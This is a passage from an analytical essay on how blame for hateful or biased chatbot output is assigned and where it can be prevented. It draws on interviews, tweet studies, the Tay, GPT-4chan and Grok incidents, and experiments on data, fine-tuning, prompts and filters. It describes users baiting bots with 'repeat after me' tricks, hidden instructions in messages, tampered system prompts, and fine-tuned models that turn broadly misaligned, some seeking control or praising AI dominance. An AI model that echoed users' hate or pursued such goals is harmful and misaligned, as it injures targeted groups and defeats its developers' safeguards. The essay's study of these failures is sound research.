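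Other participants saw the role of data in assigning blame differently. Divya also began by saying that no specific group was responsible, but then said that only developers who know the data pipeline could remove the bias. Manish, himself a developer, criticized colleagues who dismiss the problem by saying "data in, data out". In his view, they can't ignore the garbage they feed into a model. Paul thought an AI could be given bad data and produce biased results without being biased itself. He said the bad guy was "Not the AI, but the person who gave the order." He had served on an AI ethics committee that broke up partly because some members wanted to treat AI as a moral agent.

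Anthis and colleagues don't count how many people gave each answer. With responses spread over data, developers, firms and governments, the "most common" answer could come from well under half of the participants. One researcher coded all the interviews. The participants came from LinkedIn lists of people attending AI events. About three-quarters were men, half lived in the United States, and many were managers, data scientists, researchers or software engineers. They know far more than the public about how models learn, but several also build such systems, so blaming the data can deflect blame from their own work. Similarly, when the researchers asked who should choose between competing goals, such as fairness and accuracy, participants consistently named people and institutions other than their own.

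### What people post unprompted

People who post on Twitter choose whom to blame without being given a list of options. Franklin and colleagues drew their sample from 23,789 tweets, each posted within a month of the incident it concerned. The incidents included those already described, a Tesla crash, the COMPAS tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and AI-generated art and text. The 563 tweets that held somebody or something responsible divided as follows.

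| Party | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 180 | 32% |
| Government | 79 | 14% |
| Company | 75 | 13% |
| "The system" | 72 | 13% |
| Third party commenting on the incident | 52 | 9% |
| Developer | 44 | 8% |
| User | 36 | 6% |
| Media | 17 | 3% |
| Data | 6 | 1% |
| Victim | 6 | 1% |

The paper's text puts the algorithm at 28%, the government at 12% and the system at 11%. Franklin and colleagues don't explain why these figures differ from the table's. Most likely the table counts every tweet that attributed an outcome to a party, including praise and neutral remarks, and the text counts only blame. Some of the 180 tweets, for example, praised algorithms for the art and writing they produced.

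This matters most for developers. A statistical grouping of the tweets produced one cluster that mostly discussed the use of algorithms in neutral terms, and only 15% of its tweets blamed anyone. That cluster held 6% of all the tweets and 71% of its tweets were about developers, so it contained roughly half of the developer mentions. Perhaps 25 of the 44 blamed a developer. Tweets about companies fell mainly into a cluster where 96% assigned blame. The ratio of blame for companies to blame for developers is therefore probably closer to three to one than to the 75 to 44 in the table. The difference is in the same direction as in YouGov's poll, though "company" on Twitter often meant a firm such as Uber or Amazon that had built the system it used.

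People who tweet about a scandal within a month of it are a self-selected group. Those who think the matter is complicated, or can't decide whom to blame, have less reason to post, which may be why Twitter has no equivalent of the 14% of Britons who told YouGov they didn't know. The short format also leaves little room for a chain of causes, so it is easier to tweet "The algorithm is racist" than to explain how a firm selected its training examples.

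Users of Character.AI write at more length on Reddit, and a few of their posts concern something close to hateful output. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* quotes a user who was annoyed that the platform's filters interrupted sexual role-play while its characters could still "say things that are degrading to people based on gender or ability". This user faults the filter, which is natural for someone who has seen one at work, but a newspaper reader may not know that it exists.

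Some of these users also had theories about data. One suspected that unwanted sexual scenes came from fan fiction in the training text. Another, startled by a character's unusual fetish, guessed that chatbots pick things up from conversations and immediately asked who was teaching them. A third was fairly sure that chatbots learn from other users and thought this made it worse. The last two traced the data to fellow users, not to the firm that might have trained on those users' chats.

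### Data as a cause and data as a culprit

The interviews and the tweets may be consistent if people cite data when they explain a bias but look for someone to hold responsible when they are angry. Manish and the Reddit user who asked who was doing the teaching both fit this explanation well. Paul fits it only partly, because the person he blames gave the AI an order and may not have chosen its data. Simon doesn't fit it at all, because he points to the data and not to any person.

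The tweets fit even less well with the idea that people only want a culprit who can reply. An algorithm can't reply any more than data can, yet it drew thirty times as many tweets. In a cluster made up entirely of complaints about bias, 27% of tweets concerned a third party, 26% the algorithm and 18% the system.

Much of the difference between the interviews and the tweets disappears when only tweets about bias are counted. The interviewers raised bias as a topic, and biased data are the usual explanation for a biased model. Most of the tweets were about topics such as crashes, jobs and censorship, for which hardly anyone would think of data. Franklin and colleagues found that people who blamed data mostly did so for the bias in them, and only 118 tweets mentioned bias. If all six tweets about data were among those 118, their share rises from 1% to 5%. If the paper's chart divides the bias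 tweets between the two kinds of incident, as it appears to, 57% of them concerned scandals that didn't involve AI. Excluding those leaves about 51 tweets, of which six would be 12%.

This figure is an upper bound, and it is based on so few tweets that classifying two or three differently would change it noticeably. But it is close to the 9% of participants in *Who's Sorry Now* who traced a chatbot's biased career advice to its training data. So about one in ten members of the public may mention the data when thinking about a biased AI. AI professionals mention it more often, and both their training and their interests give them reason to.

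Some of the remaining gap may come from how statements were coded. A person who tweets that an algorithm is racist may be thinking of its data, as may the interviewee who thought the model "might have bias", but both studies count such statements as blaming the machine. Others may use "the algorithm" as shorthand for the organisation that runs it, as the protesters at Stanford who chanted "Algorithm sucks" presumably did.

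A weaker version of the original idea remains plausible. People seem to blame whatever appears to have acted, and a model that rejects a job applicant appears to act in a way that a collection of old text does not. On this view, many people can accept data as the explanation for an output and still blame it very little. None of the researchers here asked the same people separately what caused an output and who was at fault, so this remains untested.

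The way people talk about bias may also not carry over to hate. Anthis and colleagues used a computer to sort the vocabulary of 371,312 newspaper articles mentioning AI, published between 2018 and 2024. The words closest to the topic they labelled "bias" included "discrimination", "racial" and "stereotypes", while those closest to "hate speech" included "terrorist", "propaganda" and "hackers". Five or so words per topic is thin evidence, but it suggests that journalists who wrote about AI and hate were mostly thinking of people who use machines to spread it. Readers who think of it the same way may first look for a malicious user when a chatbot produces a slur, even if the user asked an ordinary question.

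## Tay, GPT-4chan and Grok: what was blamed and what caused the output

Malicious users were involved in the best-known early case of a hateful chatbot, Microsoft's Tay. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 with the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24. Its makers, who included improvisational comedians, had built it largely from public data and meant it to learn from the people who talked to it. Within hours it was posting that Hitler was right and that it hated Jews. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours and more than 93,000 tweets.

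Tay and two later chatbots, GPT-4chan in 2022 and Grok in 2025, produced hateful output, which the experiments did not include. These cases also let us compare whom people blamed with what went wrong, although much of the evidence on causes comes from the firms.

### Microsoft's explanations for Tay

Microsoft first attributed Tay's replies to users. In a statement reproduced by Snopes (2016), the company called some of the replies "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it". A spokesperson told eWEEK that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's commenting skills.

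Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He still attributed the tweets to a "coordinated attack" by users who exploited a vulnerability, but he called the failure to prepare for it a critical oversight and took full responsibility for not foreseeing it.

In Alicke's account, failing to foresee a harm excuses someone only if a reasonable person would also have failed to foresee it. Critics thought anyone could have foreseen the harm from Tay on Twitter, which was already notorious for harassment. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, quote the designer Caroline Sinders, who considered it a design flaw that people could teach the bot to be racist. They also quote a journalist who described how users of the message boards 4chan and 8chan had baited Tay, but still wrote that "this is on Microsoft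 too".

Accounts differ on how careful Microsoft had been. Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft had apparently not filtered out racist labels or common expletives. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar suggested that the company could have blocked certain words, narrowed the range of replies or had people check Tay's tweets for the first few days. Lee wrote that his team had implemented "a lot of filtering" and stress-tested the bot, but he didn't explain what the filters covered.

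According to CNN (2016), anyone could tell Tay to "repeat after me" and it would post whatever followed, so users wrote some of the tweets themselves. Other users tricked Tay into agreeing with hateful statements. eWEEK thought Tay generated some of the offensive remarks itself. Tay could have learned these from the original public data or from messages it received that day. Microsoft gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how much of the hate Tay had learned and how much it had only repeated.

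Tay learned from conversation, so its users were also writing its training data. Blaming the users is therefore partly the same as blaming the data, and both explanations lead back to Microsoft's decision to let a bot learn from anyone on Twitter. Tay was based on the technology behind XiaoIce, a chatbot that some 40 million people were using in China, by Lee's count, apparently without similar trouble. This suggests that the audience mattered a great deal. But Chinese social networks are also less public than Twitter, as Neff and Nagy point out, and Microsoft chose to release Tay on Twitter.

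### How the press and Twitter users described Tay

*Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) examined whom the press held responsible. The study covered 56 stories from 13 online newspapers and technology sites, including *El País*, *The Guardian* and *Wired*. Three coders recorded the cause each story gave, the party it held responsible and the party it treated as harmed.

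| What the story reported | Share of stories |
|---|---|
| **Responsible:** Twitter users | 40% |
| **Responsible:** Microsoft | 17% |
| **Cause:** an orchestrated attack | about 33% |
| **Cause:** interaction between people and Tay's software | 18% |
| **Cause:** a failure of Tay's machine-learning code | 14% |
| **Harmed:** Tay, described as a human being or "baby robot" | 33% |
| **Harmed:** women, or ethnic and religious groups | 12% |
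| **Harmed:** Microsoft | 5% |

The stories blamed users more than twice as often as they blamed Microsoft. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues conclude that the press adopted a version of events that suited the company. They note that the idea of an orchestrated attack matches Lee's apology, and that 21% of the stories repeated remarks about AI that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had made at a company conference.

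The figures for responsibility are weaker evidence of bias than they look. People did set out to corrupt Tay, so a journalist who reported an attack wasn't necessarily copying Microsoft. Under Hart and Honoré's rules, someone who deliberately baits a chatbot also counts as the cause of what it does next. The coverage of harm is harder to defend, since stories that treated the chatbot as the victim outnumbered those that mentioned the groups it had insulted by nearly three to one.

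The sample is also small. The 40% is about 22 stories and the 17% is about 10. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues say their sample runs from April to November 2016, which would leave out the first week of coverage, including everything reporters wrote before Microsoft apologised.

They themselves argue that everyone who interacted with Tay shares responsibility for its behaviour, but that only Microsoft is accountable for it, which means answering for what happened and preventing a repeat. They think users should answer for the messages they sent, but not for Tay's. This is an argument about what ought to happen, so the press counts neither support nor undermine it.

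Neff and Nagy read 1,000 tweets about Tay by ordinary Twitter users, each from a different person, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016. They found two main themes. Some people saw Tay as a victim, a naive learner that humans had corrupted. They blamed society, Twitter or millennials, and one asked why Microsoft should apologise for holding up a mirror. Others saw Tay as a threat and compared it to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

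Neither theme leaves much room for the idea that a firm could have built the bot differently. But Neff and Nagy don't report how many tweets fell under each theme. They also selected tweets about Tay's actions and personality, which may have left out people who only criticised Microsoft.

### One person in every role

GPT-4chan is the simplest of the three cases, because one person made nearly all the decisions. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about AI research, released a language model that wrote like the users of /pol/, a 4chan board notorious for racism and antisemitism. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, a free model from the research group EleutherAI, on more than three years of posts from the board. He then used bots running the model to post about 15,000 messages on /pol/ in a day, without disclosing that they were bots. He also put the model online for anyone to download.

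The cause was clear because Kilcher had chosen the data for their hatefulness and boasted about how well the model captured /pol/. He described the project as a prank and argued that it had done little harm because people on the board expect both bots and foul language.

Hundreds of researchers signed a public condemnation organised by Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University. They accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it, but objected to Kilcher's decision to deploy the bot. Hugging Face, the site that hosted the model, restricted downloads and then blocked them.

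Of the real cases, this one comes closest to testing whether people blame data. The data were clearly both hateful and the source of the output, yet the signatories treated them as acceptable for others to use. They objected to what Kilcher did with the model. The earlier prediction was that people who start with the data will go on to blame whoever chose them, but these critics cared more about the release of the model than the choice of data. Most of them were AI experts, though, and a member of the public might object just as much to training a model on such text.

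Even Kilcher relied on other people's work to make GPT-4chan. Strangers had written the posts, academics had compiled them for research, and EleutherAI had trained the original model. But they had all finished their work before he made his choices, and he knew what he was making, which is a reason to hold him mainly responsible for it.

### Grok and the unauthorised change

Grok replies publicly to people who tag it on X. Its developer, xAI, merged with X in March 2025, so one company trained the chatbot, ran it and owned the network where it posted.

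Before Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, xAI had twice attributed the chatbot's behaviour to an individual. In February, Grok was following an instruction to ignore sources that called Musk or Donald Trump a leading spreader of misinformation. According to VentureBeat, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. A former xAI engineer responded by asking whether people could really change the system prompt without review.

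For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast's account asked about a player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) includes xAI's explanation that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 in the morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI admitted that someone had circumvented its code review and promised new checks on employees. xAI also published the prompt.

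xAI didn't name the person responsible for the change. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* mentions that many people suspected Musk because of the hour it was made, but the timing doesn't prove he was responsible. Grok also cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll that month. When The Decoder (2025) reported this, xAI had not said whether the same change caused it.

Blaming a rogue employee separates the programmer from the company, as some experiments do in their lists of who could be blamed. This may not help a firm much, since most Britons in YouGov's poll on AI break-ins blamed the company and few blamed its individual staff. Observers can also question the company's process controls, since one person was able to rewrite a public chatbot's instructions overnight.

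### A month of explanations

In posts on 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler, mocked Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler", a video game character. It also wrote violent sexual stories about Will Stancil, a liberal activist. xAI and Musk then gave several explanations.

| Date | Who | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | xAI | It would block hate speech before Grok posts, and update the model where "training could be improved" |
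| 9 July | Musk | Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate |
| Soon after | Musk | A "system prompt regression" had let people manipulate it |
| 12 July | xAI | A code update had brought back old instructions |
| 12 July | Musk | The underlying model takes in too much "garbage" for a system prompt to fix |
| August | Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs | "A bug, plain and simple", with no change to the training data |

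Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes most of xAI's statement of 12 July. The company wrote that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code outside the language model added instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use. They stayed live for 16 hours. Staff then ran "ablations", removing parts of the system to see whether its behaviour changed, and traced the problem to three lines. These instructed Grok to tell it like it is and not fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

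xAI reported that these lines had made Grok put engagement ahead of its "core values" and reinforce whatever users had already written in a thread, including hate speech. This partly vindicates Musk's remark about compliance. Taken literally, he had described a fault in Grok that users exploited, much as Lee had described Tay. The later statement adds that xAI's own instructions had created the fault.

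Users contributed to Grok's harmful output. Much of the trouble began when a troll account using the invented name Cindy Steinberg celebrated the deaths of children in the Texas floods. When someone asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with such posts, Grok named Hitler. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler* describes how people then competed to get worse replies. It also describes how Grok could praise Hitler when baited and call him a genocidal monster when asked a follow-up question.

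But The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* reports that observers found some antisemitic comments in threads with no clear prompt. This is hard to verify from screenshots because messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned at the time in *No, Grok, No*.

### What xAI admitted and what others inferred

xAI admitted a fault in its code and instructions. It did not admit that its training data had caused the posts. In the August letter that Jewish Insider obtained, Lim wrote that the posts did not stem from the underlying model and that the incident involved no alterations to "model parameters, training data, or fine-tuning".

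Before xAI published its explanation, outsiders already suspected the data. Harwell and Tiku, in *Grok’s Nazi tirade sparks debate*, report the theory that the posts came from text Musk had solicited, when he asked users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", combined with toxic material from sites such as 4chan. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University, told Engadget that a new approach to training would explain the posts better than a system prompt. He was referring to an instruction that xAI had publicly added to the prompt and then deleted, which was not the one in xAI's later explanation. Mowshowitz's default assumption was that fine-tuning had caused the posts.

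Mowshowitz noted that, according to all reports, the private version of Grok behaved normally while the public account was praising Hitler. This favours xAI, because if both ran on the same model, the fault must have been in something specific to the public bot, such as its instructions. But they may have run on different models. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that xAI had begun using Grok 4 before its official launch, but couldn't be sure because the company had disclosed so little.

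The explanation for Grok's posts depends on what they are compared with. The old instructions are a good explanation for why Grok behaved worse on 8 July than a few days earlier, which data that hadn't changed can't explain. But the model must be part of any explanation for why three fairly mild lines of instructions led Grok to praise Hitler. None of those lines mentions Jews, so Grok's antisemitic catchphrase about surnames must have drawn on language from elsewhere, most likely its training data or posts on X. Mowshowitz was confident that the publicly added instruction would not have had a similar effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the same may be true of the three old lines.

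The data were a background condition, like the oxygen in the house fire, and the instructions were the trigger, like the short circuit. Lim's statement that nobody had altered the data is compatible with this, but she offered too little evidence for her claim that the posts did not stem from the model. That claim also fits badly with a post reproduced in Maginative (2025), in which Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, and blamed the "garbage" in the foundation model. He was explaining why the problem was hard to fix, not what had triggered it, but if he was right, the model contributed to the posts.

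A filter might have prevented the posts whatever their cause. Messing said he would have run a hate-speech detector on Grok's replies, and xAI announced on 8 July that it had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts, which suggests that any earlier filter was weak or absent. According to 80,000 Hours, xAI was supposed to have a team watching Grok around the clock after May, yet nobody there noticed the problem until the next morning. The May incident had already warned xAI, and this kind of warning led participants in the bank experiments to rate a developer's foresight highly.

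Most of the officials and experts who commented blamed the company or Musk. Stancil compared Musk to someone who takes the seat belts off a roller coaster. A group of House members asked why a reasonable observer shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected biases in Grok's training data. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers asked whether xAI limits bias in its training sets and whether it tests updates for antisemitism. Both groups treated the data as the company's responsibility. xAI replied to the House members, but Senator Jacky Rosen, who led the Senate letter, later complained that it had answered none of her group's questions, according to her office.

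### Who acted and who was named

| Case | Decisive act | First explanation | Later explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Users baited a bot that Microsoft had let repeat and learn from anyone | Users | Users, and Microsoft's lack of foresight |
| GPT-4chan | Kilcher trained a model on hateful posts and released it | His own prank | No change |
| Grok, May | Someone changed the system prompt | An unauthorised change | No change, and no name |
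| Grok, July | xAI reactivated old instructions, by its own account | Training, then manipulation by users | Code and instructions |

After both Tay and the July Grok incident, the company first attributed much of the problem to users, then shifted towards blaming its own conduct. Public criticism may have forced the change, but the companies had also had time to investigate. Musk made his remark about compliance three days before xAI published its findings, and he may not yet have known about the old instructions. A company that comments in the first day or two has to guess at the cause, as both of these did.

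The later accounts are more candid but still narrow. Lee apologised for missing one kind of attack, and xAI for one batch of instructions. Neither dwelt on the broader decision to connect a chatbot to a social network full of trolls and let it imitate them, which made the failure likely. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that chatbots carry more risk when they take in live information from the internet. Grok soon provided another example. In mid-July xAI explained that when people asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, which had come from an earlier version's output (Willison, 2025).

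Three notorious cases can't show how often users, data or instructions cause hateful output. If a developer removes hateful pages before training, or a slur reaches only one customer, there is usually no scandal to study. All three bots also posted on public forums, where trolls have an audience and people share screenshots of the worst replies. Customers who ask a shop's chatbot about a parcel neither have nor want an audience.

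The cases also can't show how people divide blame between a developer and a separate owner, because Microsoft and xAI each filled both roles and Kilcher came close to doing so. If a retailer had rented Grok and written the three lines itself, xAI could have blamed the retailer's instructions, and the retailer could have replied that a sound model would not have responded to them by praising Hitler.

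## Who can prevent hateful output, and whether blame matches

When a chatbot that a retailer rents from a developer uses a slur, each company can blame the other. Experiments that change one stage and keep the rest the same can help settle such disputes. Researchers have done this for training data, fine-tuning, system prompts and filters, though mostly with models much smaller than those behind commercial chatbots. Many of them measured toxicity, which includes rudeness and swearing as well as hate.

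### Engineers and the data they receive

In *Biased Programmers?*, an early experiment that did not involve chatbots, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine-learning engineers each write a program to predict people's maths scores from job application details. Most of the engineers were in a university bootcamp and the rest were freelancers. Each program made predictions for the same 20,000 people, about 8.2 million predictions in total. The researchers had those people's real test scores, and they also checked whether changing only a person's gender changed a program's prediction.

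The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One received training data from a skewed sample, and another received data without that problem. The other two received the skewed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of these also received a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for skewed samples.

Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. But a third of the benefit of better data came through the engineers, who worked longer and responded more to incentives when their data were good. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most didn't follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had only seen the reminder. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people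 with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs.

These results are evidence against the idea that biased programs come mainly from prejudiced programmers. They don't show that the people behind a program are blameless, because the researchers chose the data and the engineers couldn't change that choice. At a firm, an employee chooses the data, and the experiment suggests that this choice matters more than who writes the code. Predicting maths scores is also very different from writing text, so the "mostly" in the finding may not apply to chatbots.

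### Toxic text in the main training

For a language model, the obvious equivalent is to add or remove toxic text and retrain. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained a series of small models on the same cleaned web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, up to a quarter of the total. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic, including a written instruction to be respectful, preference training (fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers), and steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it writes.

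The table gives average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, for two sets of test prompts. The first set concerns 13 demographic groups, and the second consists of unfinished sentences that tend to lead to toxic endings.

| Treatment after main training | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 / 31 | 50 / 46 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32 / 31 | 29 / 25 |
| Preference training | 39 / 30 | 27 / 13 |
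| Weak steering | 36 / 25 | 16 / 20 |
| Strong steering | 20 / 13 | 3 / 7 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment in the table. Li and colleagues think a model needs enough examples of toxic text to form a distinct internal representation of it, which later treatment can suppress without disturbing much else. Strong steering still made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Its advantage in toxicity after treatment began to shrink above 10% 4chan text.

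The models had about a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, and the researchers trained only two at each level, so developers can't assume the 10% figure applies to their own models. Still, the experiment weakens the argument that a developer is at fault simply for leaving hateful pages in the data. A developer who keeps some of those pages and then works to reduce the model's hateful output could end up with a safer chatbot than one who removes them and does nothing more. The model trained without 4chan text also produced harmful output, scoring 41 and 31 on prompts likely to elicit it.

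Removing toxic text also has a drawback for the people such text targets. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested web sentences mentioning gender or regional origin with four filters that developers use on training data and three that check a chatbot's messages. One training-data filter, a list of sexual words, flagged 77% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people, counting only sentences that at least one filter had flagged. All four training-data filters passed 2,948 sentences that one of the message filters classed as toxic or demeaning.

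Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the training-data filters flagged. That figure probably overstates the filters' error rate on ordinary text, because the researchers picked many sentences on which the filters disagreed. Developers may be able to discard less text by rewriting toxic passages instead of deleting them. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes using a language model to do this, which kept most of the passages' meaning and made the resulting models less toxic.

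### Fine-tuning that undoes earlier work

Fine-tuning normally makes a chatbot better behaved, but it can also make it worse, even when the new training material contains no hate. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave bad answers about 20% of the time and the original gave none, according to the publisher's Japanese summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (Nature Asia, 2026). Some of the answers favoured enslaving humanity to AI, which isn't hatred of a particular group.

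A firm would have struggled to predict this from the training text alone. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when it was equally insecure but had an educational purpose. The kind of bad behaviour also depends on the training material. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice recommended harmful things. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects.

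In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) studied a much more ordinary kind of further training, which teaches chatbots to work through problems step by step. They gave 1,200 prompts that tend to draw toxic replies to models with and without this training. The system prompt was neutral in one condition and forbade toxic content in another. The scores again run from 0 to 100.

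| Further training | Neutral system prompt | System prompt forbids toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 | 13.5 |
| Imitating a stronger model | 20.3 | 13.8 |
| Rewards for good reasoning | 31.4 | 20.9 |
| Worked examples of reasoning | 41.9 | 40.9 |

Each row averages a different handful of models, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so small differences between rows mean little. But the last row is hard to dismiss because toxicity more than doubled, even though training on worked examples isn't meant to make a model offensive.

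Whoever fine-tunes the model therefore takes on some of the control, and sometimes that is the owner. A retailer that fine-tunes a model on its own customer-service records could weaken the developer's safeguards even if the records contain no hateful sentences. The retailer could hardly foresee which replies would go wrong, but it could run the same toxicity test before and after fine-tuning, and withdraw the new version or add a filter if the score rose.

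Developers may eventually be able to limit how far bad behaviour spreads when a model is fine-tuned on harmful material. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that deleting a small set of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, before such fine-tuning reduced the spread to other subjects. Deleting weights identified using one kind of harmful material often helped with other kinds too. A firm that only rents access to a model can't delete its weights.

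### What a system prompt can and can't do

An owner can also write instructions such as "do not generate toxic content". In Kini and colleagues' table, such instructions reduced the toxicity score by about a quarter in models without the further training, but by only about 2% in models that had learned from worked examples. The retailer's instructions may be equally sensible in both cases, but their effect depends on a model that somebody else trained. Li and colleagues found similar variation. Their respectful instruction nearly halved the 4chan model's score on unfinished sentences but barely changed the other model's.

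Instructions can also make a chatbot worse, as xAI's account of Grok's posts in July 2025 implies, but they are quick to change. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reproduces changes xAI made to Grok's prompt within a week that month, including a line telling it never to "parrot" its context. The paper also points out that users, who normally can't see a system prompt, may attribute the prompt's effects to the model. If so, some of the blame people place on the machine or its developer may belong to an owner who wrote bad instructions.

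### Filters and their price

A filter can block a hateful reply whatever caused it, so it is the most general safeguard an owner has. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial filters in 2024. The table shows the filters' errors on two sets of text, half of it hateful. One set consists of long comments with explicit hate, and the other mainly of machine-written sentences with implicit hate. The last column shows the cost of filtering a million 500-character chatbot replies at the published prices.

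| Service | Explicit hate: missed / false alarms | Implicit hate: missed / false alarms | Price per million replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% / 8% | 52% / 7% | $500 |
| Google Natural Language | 2% / 58% | 36% / 39% | $2,500 |
| Microsoft Azure | 28% / 20% | 64% / 16% | $400 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 26% / 17% | 33% / 6% | Free |
| Perspective | 21% / 3% | 75% / 1% | Free |

The 33% for OpenAI is probably a misprint. The paper also reports 70% accuracy for the filter, which, with equal numbers of hateful and harmless sentences, would mean that it missed about 54% of the hateful ones.

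All five services would be affordable for a retailer, though Perspective's limit of one query a second would be too slow for a busy chatbot. False alarms are a bigger problem. If 100 of a million replies were hateful, and Amazon's filter made errors at its rates for explicit hate, it would stop 92 of the 100 but also block about 75,000 harmless replies. The real number should be much lower for parcel enquiries, since Hartmann and colleagues found that filters often react to the names of groups, which replies about parcels rarely contain. A shop also loses little by replacing a blocked reply with "Please contact our staff", but a chatbot that discusses history or religion can't do that so easily.

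The owner sets the threshold score above which the filter blocks a reply, and decides what happens then. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that poorly chosen thresholds cause some of the errors, and they want the firms selling filters to give better guidance. So an owner that buys a filter and leaves it on an unsuitable setting shares the fault with the supplier.

Some filters examine the user's message instead of the reply. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a filter called Jev reduced the share of harmful requests that a chatbot answered from 73.2% to 2.4%, but it also blocked some harmless ones. Jev would probably not have helped in the parcel case, because the shopper's question was innocent and Jev examines a reply only if the request looked somewhat suspicious. Request filters protect a firm against malicious users, so a firm that also wants to protect ordinary users from its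 chatbot needs to filter replies.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer that rents out its model can retrain it, add a filter or cut off a careless customer. It loses these options once it lets people download the model's files. *The Safety Divide*, a December 2025 study by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), tested 17 downloadable models with ten prompts on antisemitism, extremism and weapons, ten times each. ADL combined refusals, evasions and harmful content into a "guardrail score" out of 100.

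Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest, at 84, and Google's Gemma-3 lowest, at 57. ADL excluded from this ranking an OpenAI model that scored 99 by refusing nearly everything. When the models were prompted for Holocaust denial, 14% of responses were harmful. None of the models refused a prompt based on an old antisemitic conspiracy theory.

For comparison, ADL tested two OpenAI models that the public can't download. GPT-4o scored 94, but the newer GPT-5 scored only 75, which is in the middle of the range for downloadable models. ADL suggests that GPT-5 gives partial, safe answers where GPT-4o refused. The score is also crude because it relies partly on keywords such as "racist", which also appear in condemnations of racism, although people reviewed some of the answers. The test gives stronger evidence that developers release models with very different safeguards than that downloadable models are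 worse as a class.

Whoever runs a downloaded copy of a model controls it, regardless of these scores. They can fine-tune it, rewrite its instructions and add or omit a filter without the developer knowing. Microsoft offers a safety tool for its models, but ADL points out that nobody has to use it. The developer chose what to release and how thoroughly to test it, but once a copy is downloaded, only the person or firm running it can prevent hateful replies.

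### What users can prevent

*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) separates chatbots that produce harmful content themselves, which it names after Tay, from "yea-sayers" that respond badly to a user's harmful words. Users can prevent the second kind of harm by not writing those words, but they can do little about the first except stop using the chatbot.

Even deliberate provocation affects models differently. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026), the same prompt led to toxic output in 27 of 100 runs on one model, LLaMA, and in 3 of 100 on another, OLMo. The gap is somewhat inflated because the prompt was LLaMA's worst, and a prompt picked that way will usually look milder on another model. Still, a user typing the same words could face very different risks depending on which firm's model they use. Commercial chatbots also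 differ. OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026) summarises another ADL test, in which Grok did worst of six leading models at detecting and countering antisemitic and extremist content.

A rate of 27 in 100 also means that the user got no toxic output on most attempts. A user who provokes a chatbot can't be sure of getting the output they want, while a developer that runs the prompt a few hundred times can estimate the rate quite well.

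### Measuring responsibility when several causes combine

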